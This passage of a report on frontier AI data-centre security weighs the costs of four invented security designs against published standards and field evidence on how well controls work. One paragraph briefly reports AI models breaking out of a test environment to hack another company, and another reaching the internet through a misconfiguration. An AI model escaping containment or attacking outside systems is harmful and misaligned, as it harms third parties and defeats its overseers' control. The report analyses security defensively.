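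The more optimistic view of SL5 at RAND covers only sites that run finished models. These sites do not have to take in a constant stream of training data and new research code, which are the hardest things to secure according to the SL5 draft. The two positions are therefore compatible. The SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres with frontier developers, according to a researcher's profile at MATS, a research training programme, and this work may provide evidence from working systems.

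### Guidance from NIST and the gaps in older standards

NIST has not yet set a comparable standard. Guo and Tomlinson published their analysis in July 2026 as a draft, open for public comment until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and lists threats and possible solutions. It leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. Organisations outside government may use the guidance voluntarily.

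Most of the advice is too general for an inspector to test whether a developer has followed it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend strong monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. An inspector could test the approval requirement by trying to deploy a model without approval. They say little about data flow, noting only that some high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways. The hypothetical developer could follow all this advice and still keep the 10-gigabit link that fails its 180-day test. The draft therefore rules out none of the four designs, although it may help the developer notice threats that its own analysis missed.

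The NIST draft also differs from the SL5 draft on confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a protected area. Guo and Tomlinson write that this isolates data even from the data centre's operators. Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious because the products on sale don't protect against physical attacks. An operator with physical access to the chips could attempt such an attack, so the invented developer shouldn't treat confidential computing as a substitute for two-person rules and locked rooms.

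The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and found that none was designed for AI training, so a developer's existing certificates may not be enough. The standards work well in the ordinary data centres they were written for, where much of the defence consists of inspecting traffic that enters or leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between the accelerators (the specialised chips that do the training), over networks that have no points at which to inspect it. A developer might therefore have no equipment that could meet a requirement to inspect all internal traffic.

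The foundation also thinks existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, the snapshots that let a long training run resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. If the invented developer builds design C but stores its checkpoints outside the enclave, a thief can take one without using the capped link. The 180-day rule should therefore cover every copy of the weights, and the inspector should ask for a list of them.

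Research insights do not have even draft requirements of this kind. RAND has defined five security levels for them, but calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A developer can use the framework to judge how much protection an insight would need against a given attacker, but it does not include a pass-or-fail test for a design.

More standards are being developed. The programme for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a framework for a government standard for AI data centres, and adapting ICD 705 to those data centres. The SL3 standard could be the most useful of these in the near term, because an auditor could use it to check the estimate that frontier companies are at roughly SL3.

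Governments could also penalise companies that fail to meet a security standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based on input from 21 experts, recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. Governments could then include it in their purchasing and export requirements. A company that failed to meet it might lose a contract or an export licence, which is a stronger incentive than criticism from its own security chief.

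### What developers have promised

AI companies have also set requirements for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0). The common elements include capability thresholds, at which a model could pose a severe risk and needs new safeguards, and measures to prevent unauthorised access to model weights.

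The 180-day rule applies to the invented developer's weights whatever the model can do, but a requirement tied to a capability threshold depends on the developer first measuring the model's abilities. If the testers underestimate those abilities, the stricter security requirement never takes effect, and an inspector who looks only at the data centre will find nothing wrong. Using a threshold saves money because the developer does not pay for protection that a weak model doesn't need. A developer that uses thresholds should therefore have someone check the capability tests as carefully as the security measures.

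Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the change makes the requirement much harder to check, because an inspector who found inadequate safeguards would also have to know how far behind the competitors were, which Anthropic's own staff can only estimate.

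OpenAI's security requirements did stop some of its work. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It had strengthened its security controls, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, so its decision did not depend on an agreed probability of harm.

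The pause also applied only to work that fell short of the controls. This gave each team a reason to comply, because it could start again once it met them. But OpenAI both set the requirement and judged who had met it, and could have relaxed the controls instead. The invented developer can make that harder by deciding in advance what will stop if a test fails. If it chooses design C, for example, it could rule that all work inside the enclave stops when the gateway exceeds 1 megabit a second, and that only the board can allow an exception.

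## What security costs, including lost speed

Stopping all work inside an enclave for a few days would cost the hypothetical developer a great deal. Adding up invoices alone will therefore understate the cost of any design that changes how its researchers work.

### Eight parts of the cost

The developer can split the cost of each design into eight parts and label each figure as quoted, measured or guessed. A quoted figure is a price a supplier has offered for the work. A measured figure comes from running a system and recording the result. Any other figure is a guess, even if an expert made it carefully.

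| Part | What it includes | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Shielded rooms, interlocking doors, separate cabling | Quoted once a contractor has drawings, guessed before that |
| Hardware | Encryption devices, the capped gateway, staging machines | Quoted |
| Staff | Guards, custodians, vetting | Pay known, numbers guessed |
| Audit | Outside inspectors | Guessed until an auditor makes an offer |
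| Computing overhead | Capacity that encryption and monitoring use up | Measured on small systems |
| Slower research | Waiting for approvals, transfers and reviews | Guessed |
| Delayed release | Profit and lead lost while a model waits | Guessed |
| Later retrofit | Rebuilding a site that proves too weak | Guessed |

Staff costs are easy to underestimate. The two-person rule that Thiergart and colleagues set for protected rooms applies around the clock, so each room needs 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. At about $200,000 per employee, staffing one room costs about $1.7 million a year. The developer can look up the pay but needs a floor plan to know how many rooms it will have to staff.

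The cost of a cheaper design should include the cost of adding security later. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, though it does not measure the difference. A developer that picks design B should record that it may have to upgrade to C in two years, and pay more than if it had built C from the start.

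### The site as a yardstick

A security cost of $300 million is small compared with the cost of the site. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre owned by a large US cloud company costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion in total. This includes running costs such as electricity and wages, plus a yearly share of the capital cost. Epoch calculates that share with a capital recovery factor, the fraction of a purchase that the owner must earn back each year to cover wear and the return investors expect. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so $100 million of extra servers counts as $24 million a year and $100 million of extra walls as $13 million.

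The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch puts it at about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. The model assumes average US prices, a single type of Nvidia server and power drawn entirely from the grid. Epoch does not offer it as an estimate for any real facility. An earlier version, for a smaller site with older servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt.

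These are the invented developer's costs over three years, beyond the baseline of design A. Each range runs from a reasonably optimistic total to a reasonably pessimistic one, and actual costs could fall outside it.

| Design | Incremental cost over three years | Midpoint | Midpoint per year as a share of the site's yearly cost | Equivalent time with the site idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current practice | $0 | $0 | 0% | none |
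| B: hardened access | $40–80 million | $60 million | 0.2% | about 3 days |
| C: weight enclave | $200–400 million | $300 million | 1.2% | about 13 days |
| D: isolated facility | $1.2–2.1 billion | $1.65 billion | 6.5% | about 71 days |

All these costs are invented and based on the assumption that the new controls do not slow the site as a whole. The developer should write that assumption down, because if it is wrong, the ranges for C and D are far too low.

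### Published prices

Nevo writes that building full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". This total covers an unstated number of government-owned sites and is not broken down. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which draws partly on Epoch's data, puts the cost of building an ordinary one-gigawatt AI site at $35 billion to $60 billion. Tens of billions would therefore buy roughly one such site without any special security.

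Suppose an SL5 site cost $50 billion and an ordinary site of the same size cost $47 billion. Security would then cost $3 billion, and a critic who quoted the full $50 billion would overstate that cost almost seventeenfold. This subtraction is impossible with Nevo's figure because he does not state what the same sites would have cost without the extra protection, so his figure neither supports nor contradicts the invented range for design D.

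In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of outside audit, covering safety as well as security. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lightest level, about $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, which they don't think are feasible yet. They call all these figures very uncertain.

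Uncertainty about the audits' cost hardly matters for the expensive designs. Three yearly audits at $600,000 each come to $1.8 million. If that estimate were ten times too low, the audits would cost $18 million, which is less than a tenth of the lower figure for design C but nearly half of the lower figure for design B.

### Computing overhead

The best measurements of any security cost concern confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. When the models answered users' requests, the protection reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software, but by 30 to 40 per cent with some standard settings. Training steps took 10 to 13 per cent longer, or 24 per cent longer in FP8, a more compact number format.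 The chips calculate about as fast with the protection on, but they have to encrypt the data they send one another, and they send a lot of it during training.

Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in finding a low overhead, although they publish the unflattering numbers too. A bigger problem is that they tested one machine, while developers train frontier models on thousands. With the protection on, chips in different machines can no longer exchange data directly and must pass it through the main processors, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. For a large training run, 13 per cent is probably too low. They also found that such measurements easily go wrong. An early run put the overhead at 16 per cent for a task whose real overhead was 2 per cent, because previous jobs had left a chip in a bad state.

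*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger slowdowns for answering requests on one older chip. The throughput gaps for two models are 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, measured as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are about 15 and 17.5 per cent. For the first model, a developer would therefore lose about 15 per cent of its output or have to buy 17.7 per cent more chips to maintain it. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic.

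One per cent more capacity costs the invented site $85 million a year, or $255 million over three years. Design C as described does not use confidential computing. If the developer added it and needed 3 per cent more capacity across the site, the extra cost would be $765 million over three years, more than twice the midpoint of C's cost range.

Monitoring also uses computing capacity. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported that figure for the controls OpenAI introduced in August. Twenty per cent more capacity for the whole invented site would cost $1.7 billion a year, more than D's midpoint for all three years. The real cost depends on how much of the site's work needs such monitoring. A developer that would monitor its models under every design should also put the expense in the baseline, where it does not affect the comparison.

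### From prices to a range

Each of these figures comes from a single setting or a few experts, and the developer has to use them to estimate a range for a site that hasn't been built. Public auditors and finance ministries have worked on the same problem for roads, hospitals and weapons.

Estimators start with a common baseline. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to describe "business as usual" and keep it among the options until the end. Officials must leave out sunk costs, which have already been incurred and which no decision can change. If the developer has already bought land for the site, the purchase price doesn't count against any design, but the income from selling or letting the land might. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021), written for large British projects, asks for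 the same top-level breakdown in every estimate, with consistent units and adjustment for inflation. Without that consistency, design D might look cheaper only because its estimate left out the guards.

The next step is to find a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough to learn from. The UK government describes how to get a high estimate, called a P90 value, by ranking these projects by cost and taking the 90th percentile, which only one project in ten exceeds. No such set exists for isolated AI sites of one gigawatt. The developer can still divide design D into parts with a cost history, such as ordinary data halls and government rooms for secret material. Anything without a history, such as the effect on research, remains a guess.

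Past projects also show how far final costs differ from planners' estimates. The UK government wants each public body to measure its average forecasting error and raise its new estimates of cost and time accordingly. The government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* provides generic percentages for bodies without records of past errors. A guide for the health service in Wales, *Optimism bias*, takes its table of percentages from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's study of cost overruns. Percentages for broad categories of public project are a crude guide to overruns in AI security, but ignoring overruns would be worse. If final bills for comparable shielding work averaged 30 per cent more than the quotes (an invented figure), a quote of $50 million should enter the estimate as $65 million.

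Overruns are also more common than savings, so an estimator who adds up the most likely cost of every part gets a total that is too low. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, gives the example of a programme buying 32 drones in *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*. Estimators give a lowest, a most likely and a highest cost for each of seven components. The most likely costs add up to $77 million per drone, or $2.47 billion for all 32. A computer then picks a random cost for each component from its range, adds up the seven costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The total is $2.47 billion or less in only about 15 per cent of the runs. Half the totals exceed $2.61 billion, and a manager who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget needs $2.79 billion.

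Software causes most of the gap. Its most likely cost is $35.5 million per drone, but it could cost $17 million more and only about $3 million less. Security projects also have parts where the possible loss is much larger than the possible saving. A new approval procedure might save a few hours if it goes well but hold up hundreds of researchers if it goes badly. GAO adds that experts' ranges cover only 60 to 85 per cent of possible outcomes, so estimators sometimes widen them. A cautious board would budget for more than the midpoints of the invented developer's ranges, although these are convenient for quick sums.

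The last step is to ask which parts rise together. Suppose a project has four parts, and the cost of each has a standard deviation (a typical distance from its average) of $30 million. If the four vary independently, some overruns and savings cancel out:

√(4 × 30²) = $60 million

If they all rise and fall together, nothing cancels:

4 × 30 = $120 million

An estimator who wrongly assumes that costs are independent therefore gets a range half as wide as it should be. In security projects, one late building can raise nearly every other cost. The developer keeps paying guards at the old site, stores chips it cannot use, postpones the audit and releases its model late. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority warns that delays have a disproportionate effect on cost. GAO reports in *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* that it has too often seen compressed schedules fail and raise costs.

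The authority concedes that links between risks are hard to analyse. For new kinds of project at an early stage, it recommends a few explicit scenarios rather than a large simulation, which can give false certainty when the data is thin. The developer could add up all the low figures for one scenario and all the high figures for another. This assumes the figures always move together, which makes the range somewhat too wide, but that is safer than making it too narrow.

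### When the site stands idle

At $8.5 billion a year, the invented site costs about $23.3 million a day, so the midpoint of design C pays for about 13 days:

$300 million ÷ $23.3 million ≈ 13

If the enclave's approvals and transfers delayed all the site's work by 13 days over three years, the delay would cost as much as the enclave. Thirteen days is 1.2 per cent of that time, or less than six minutes of an eight-hour day. The break-even delay is about 8 days with Epoch's shorter lifespan for the chips and about 16 with its longer one.

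Two security incidents delayed OpenAI's training in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*, and did not restart a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not put a price on them. On 20 September another model reached the internet through a faulty setting. OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), and resumed on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

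If the invented site stood completely idle for 14 days and then for another 11, it would lose about $580 million, nearly twice the midpoint of C. This is an upper bound on the wasted capacity, because a pause in training rarely stops everything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's summer pause. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code and then cleared its workloads one at a time, although a "significant number" of those for its Astra model were still waiting in mid-August.

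Chips that cannot train a model can often answer customers' questions instead. Since the developer has already paid for them, its real loss is the value of the planned work minus the value of whatever the chips do in the meantime. A rough estimate multiplies the cost of an idle site by the share of capacity that has nothing useful to do. If that share were 30 per cent, a two-week pause would cost the invented site about $98 million instead of $326 million:

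14 × $23.3 million × 0.30 ≈ $98 million

Switching the machines off would save little, because Epoch's inputs imply that electricity costs about $590 million a year, only 7 per cent of the site's cost.

These pauses also don't show that stronger security takes more time than weaker security. OpenAI stopped both times because its existing controls had failed. The invented developer could face similar stoppages if it stays with design A, so it should include that lost time in the baseline instead of attributing it to C or D.

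A late release can cost more than the machine time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". If customers wait, the developer loses a few weeks of sales, but if they sign contracts with a competitor, it may lose those customers for years. The upper bound does not include this loss, so the developer needs to estimate it separately. If that estimate counts lost revenue, adding the cost of the idle machines for the same weeks would count part of the loss twice, because the revenue would have paid for the machines.

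Isolation can slow research even when no work is halted. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the open internet, and InfoCom describes the large indexed collection of saved web pages that OpenAI built for them to use instead. Design D goes much further and cuts off the whole data centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that full separation would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security benefit would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

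If design D made the invented site 5 per cent less productive, which is a pure guess, the lost work would cost about $1.3 billion over three years. That is slightly more than the lower end of D's cost range, and it would nearly double the cost of the design. The developer should report this guess on its own line so that the board can see how much of D's cost comes from contractors' quotes and how much from an opinion about researchers' productivity.

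## What is known about how much security measures reduce risk

Studies of security benefits are scarcer than price quotes, and most are of lower quality. CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, looked for sound studies when it designed a security assessment for local governments. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* reports that CACR rejected many sources, including some from governments, because they did not publish their methods, and accepted only three.

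Even a sound study may not measure the quantity a developer needs. The chance of theft has two parts:

probability of theft = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds

Login records can help researchers estimate how often defences stop attempted break-ins. Insurance claims combine this with how often attackers try, so a company may have few claims because its defences work or because nobody has tried to break in.

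### A ranking of measures

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared security measures with what happened to organisations under real attack. The studies contained 128 results, but their methods differed so much that Woods and Seymour compared how the measures ranked within each study instead of averaging the effects.

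Reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can try to exploit, came first, and patching software quickly came second. Some effects were large. One insurer found that firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and that firms with a single unpatched critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to file one.

Part of a company's attack surface comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. A developer with a one-gigawatt site can close unused connections, but it will still be a large target.

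Woods and Seymour used only field data because calculations on paper can overstate how well a measure works. They cite an analysis of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic precautions, on four invented companies. The scheme fully or partly countered 98.5 per cent of the 137 software flaws that affected those companies. But the analysis assumed prompt patching and used a random sample of flaws, whereas attackers only ever exploit about 5 per cent of known flaws and choose the ones that serve them best.

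They found no product that worked everywhere, and concluded that how a firm runs a measure matters more than whether it has one. The invented developer's design B includes "closer monitoring", but that is too vague to match to any of these results. The developer would have to specify who watches which machines, and how quickly they respond.

### Questionnaires compared with insurance claims

The largest effect in the review comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which asks its clients hundreds of questions about their security. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, its analysts compared the answers with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each measure they calculated a "signal strength", the probability of an incident among firms without the measure divided by the probability among firms with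 it. If the measure caused the whole difference, the risk reduction would be:

1 − 1 ÷ signal strength

| Measure | Signal strength | Implied risk reduction | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Control of administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
| Advanced protection software on each computer | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
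| Security operations centre with basic alerts | 2.19 | 54% | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |

The 82 per cent figure for hardening is weaker evidence than it looks, because 96 per cent of firms had the measure and the analysts were comparing nearly all firms with a small and probably unusual remainder. Suppose the sample had 1,000 firms and 2 per cent of the hardened ones had an incident (both figures are invented). A ratio of 5.58 would then mean four or five incidents among the 40 firms without hardening. With three incidents the ratio would be about 3.8, and with six it would be about 7.5.

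A bigger difficulty is that careful firms differ from careless ones in many ways at once. Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of an incident, while the careless half have a 4 per cent chance. Suppose also that 90 per cent of careful firms, but only 30 per cent of careless ones, own a security tool that has no effect.

With the gadget: (0.9 × 1% + 0.3 × 4%) ÷ 1.2 = 1.75%

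Without it: (0.1 × 1% + 0.7 × 4%) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.63%

The useless gadget gets a signal strength of about 2.1, almost as high as that of a security operations centre. This may also explain why, in the table, fast patching of high-severity flaws has a stronger signal than fast patching of critical flaws, which are more serious. Firms that aim to fix even the less urgent flaws within a week are rare, and they probably do many other things well.

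Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately and warns readers not to multiply the results. Multiplying the signal strengths of its ten best measures would give the implausible result that a firm with all ten is nearly 2,000 times safer than a firm with none. A developer that adds up the benefits of separate measures in design B would make a similar mistake.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making good defences look harmful in a simple comparison of firms. Woods and Seymour point out that financial firms suffer many attacks despite good security, because criminals prefer to attack banks.

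The broker's later figures are smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms which rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25 per cent of computers covered by endpoint detection and response (software that looks for signs of intrusion on individual machines) goes with a further 10 per cent drop in the chance of a breach. If that held at every step, going from no coverage to full coverage would cut the chance by about a third:

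1 − 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.34

The result on rehearsals is somewhat suspect, because a plan for after a breach shouldn't do much to prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages good habits and better use of other measures. It could equally be that well-run firms are more likely both to hold rehearsals and to avoid breaches. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first gives a developer reason to expect that more rehearsals would reduce breaches.

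### Why a login measure can look both excellent and weak

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, examined business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked, that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of login sessions and determined which accounts intruders had taken over. From these cases, the team estimated that 0.0079 per cent of all accounts with MFA had been compromised, against 1.0071 per cent of those without:

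1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%

This estimate involves a lot of scaling up. Each confirmed takeover of an account without MFA represents about 466 in the whole population, and each one with MFA represents about 39. But even if the first multiplier were double what it should be, the reduction would still be 98.4 per cent, so errors of that size don't matter much. Meyer and colleagues also checked 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried a leaked password, and found that MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of the attacks. This is stronger evidence because every account in the group had been attacked and its password had already failed to protect it.

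Google's researchers got similar results from a different sample. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, tested fourteen kinds of extra login check against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. Checks that used the owner's device stopped all automated attempts and over 94 per cent of those that began with phishing, while questions about personal knowledge stopped as few as 10 per cent of the phishing-based ones. Google's summary, quoted in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), separates the attackers by how selective they were:

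| Extra check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% stopped | 96% stopped | 76% stopped |
| Prompt on the owner's device | 100% stopped | 99% stopped | 90% stopped |

The results of Marsh McLennan's 2023 comparison seem contradictory. Firms that required multi-factor authentication for all three of remote logins, administrators and their most sensitive data had a signal strength of only 1.44, which implies a 31 per cent reduction in risk. Two of the three requirements scored below 1 on their own, which, taken literally, would mean that they increase risk.

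Much of the gap could come from counting companies instead of accounts. An attacker who wants to get into a company needs only one employee's account. Suppose attackers hold the passwords of 100 employees and MFA fails in 1.44 per cent of attempts, the rate that Meyer and colleagues measured for leaked passwords. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0144)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 77%

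Without MFA, the company's chance of an intrusion would be close to 100 per cent. A measure that protects each account almost perfectly therefore lowers that chance by less than a quarter. The real figure depends on how many passwords the attackers have and whether anyone reacts to the failed attempts. Woods and Seymour offer two more explanations, that firms may apply MFA inconsistently and that the broker's large clients may face more capable attackers.

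The extra checks also delay legitimate users. In the Google study, Doerfler and colleagues found that the checks caused 52 per cent of legitimate users to fail to sign in, although 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short time. A developer's staff would carry the right devices and should have less trouble, but the time they lose should be counted with the other delays to research.

### Exercises and the opinions of practitioners

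*Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) studies security measures using a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants try to break into a system that the organisers have prepared. Unlike claims data, this format lets organisers set the same attackers against two systems that differ in a single measure, so the comparison isn't affected by some owners being more careful than others. The organisers also know about every attempt.

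Such exercises are a limited guide for the invented developer because they don't show how often real attackers would come, and because the participants lack the years and budget of a state. An organiser also needs about 200 independent attempts on each system to distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one with reasonable reliability. A few teams competing over a weekend can find a hole in the defences, but they make too few attempts to measure the success rate.

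In 2019, the Oxford group also surveyed 30 people who defend or test networks for a living, and interviewed seven (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021, *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*). Most respondents rated every one of 20 standard measures as effective or very effective, so the survey could be used to justify buying almost any of them. When respondents were asked to name up to three of the best, no more than seven of the 30 chose the same measure.

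The comments are more useful than the ratings. One respondent wrote that anti-malware software works against mass-market attacks but "won’t help you much if you’re defending against nation states". An interviewee with a background in defence said that failures usually involve several measures at once. Respondents showed a weak tendency to rate measures more highly when they thought organisations seldom used them. Axon and colleagues suggest that people may expect more from measures whose failures they haven't seen. People could expect more from design D for the same reason, since hardly anyone has worked in an isolated one-gigawatt data centre.

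### Unseen incidents, missing firms and interested researchers

Insurance claims data covers ransom demands and fraud, which victims notice, much better than espionage, because a victim may never find out that a thief has copied a file. The data can also make monitoring look useless. If monitoring cuts a firm's breaches from ten to five but raises the share the firm notices from 40 per cent to 80 per cent, the firm records four breaches either way.

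Insurers also have data only on the firms they insure. Marsh McLennan says that clients lacking its key measures risked being refused cover, so the worst-protected firms may be missing from the data. A firm that wants insurance also has a reason to say on the questionnaire that it uses a measure, even if it doesn't. If some firms do this, unprotected firms are counted as protected, and a measure that works looks less effective than it is.

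Researchers tend to study the security measures they can observe. From outside, they can scan a company's web and mail servers but not its internal permissions or staff vetting. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect and advise against treating a lack of findings about a measure as a sign that it fails. Designs C and D differ from current practice mostly in internal measures, which outside scans don't cover.

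Commercial interests affect which results get published. Microsoft and Google studied their own login systems, and both would have been reluctant to publish a failure. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top of their ranking consists of measures that are hard to sell, such as closing ports and installing patches. That is a fair argument for the order of the measures, but it doesn't help much with the size of their effects, which a developer must know to compare a measure's benefit with its price.

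### What carries over to a developer facing a state

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary firms and criminals looking for money. These criminals can switch to another firm if the first is well protected, so part of the benefit in insurance claims data may come from diverting attacks to other firms. A state that wants a particular developer's model will instead look for another way to get it, so the developer should expect a smaller reduction in risk than insurers measure.

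Google's figures show the same pattern. Text-message codes fail to stop 4 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 24 per cent of targeted attacks. "Targeted" in that study still means someone going after an individual's account, so a state's best operation could succeed even more often, though nobody has data on how much more.

The benefit also depends on what the developer already uses. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that 90 to 100 per cent of the firms in the broker's data used MFA by 2025. A frontier developer almost certainly uses it too, so Microsoft's 99 per cent figure is already part of its baseline. Moving from design A to design B only replaces one kind of MFA with a better one. Marsh McLennan found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds. In Google's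 data, replacing text messages with prompts on a device cuts successful targeted attacks from 24 per cent to 10 per cent, a reduction of 58 per cent. The two results differ sixfold because one counts breached companies and the other counts hijacked accounts. If the invented developer uses them in a benefit range, it should label what each one measures.

| Change of design | Closest evidence | What nobody has measured |
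|---|---|---|
| A to B: stricter logins | 9% fewer company breaches, or 58% fewer hijacked accounts | The effect on a state that can try other routes |
| A to B: closer monitoring | Signal strength of 2.19 for a basic security operations centre, against having none | The gain for a firm that already has one |
| B to C: weight enclave with a capped link | First place for reducing the attack surface; the calculated copying time of 185 days | How often staff would catch a thief in that time |
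| C to D: full isolation | First place for reducing the attack surface | Any difference in the rate of theft |

The field studies suggest that the expensive designs reduce risk, but they don't show by how much. An enclave and complete isolation both reduce what an outsider can reach, but a board can't use a study of open ports at large companies to decide whether isolation is worth over a billion dollars more than a capped link.

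RAND's 2024 report fills this gap with expert judgement. It assesses how feasible each route to stealing weights would be for each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. The assessments are useful for finding routes that a design leaves open, and some of the experts may know of operations that never became public. But the assessments are opinions about whether an attack would succeed if someone tried it, not counts of actual attacks. The experts also disagreed most about the top two security levels, where the hypothetical developer is considering spending the most.

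Expert opinion has also been a doubtful guide where data later became available. Marsh McLennan reports that before the 2023 comparison, most insurers ranked endpoint protection, MFA and control of administrator rights highest. In the comparison, hardening ranked above all three, though the comparison's flaws mean the insurers may still be right. There are too few isolated AI sites to run even a flawed comparison of this kind on them.

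### The empty record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, but the record is too short to show that current security practice works.

Suppose ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years, which makes 30 developer-years (a round number for the sum, not a count). Suppose also that every theft becomes public and that every year carries the same risk. The highest yearly probability that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of an empty record is:

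1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Over a three-year planning period this amounts to about 26 per cent. So even if every theft becomes known, a record with no thefts is compatible with a one-in-four chance that a given developer loses its weights over that period.

In practice some thefts would stay secret. If only a share of them becomes public, the developer has to divide the 9.5 per cent by that share:

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound per year | Upper bound over three years |
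|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 50% | 19% | 47% |
| 20% | 48% | 86% |
| 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |

If fewer than about 9.5 per cent of attacks become public, the record sets no upper limit on the risk. Judging by what many of RAND's experts reported, state attacks seldom become public, so the bottom rows may be the relevant ones for the strongest attackers. The calculation also treats all 30 years alike, which is optimistic because models have become more valuable. If only the latest year for each developer resembles the present, the upper bound on the risk over three years is 59 per cent, even if every attack becomes public.

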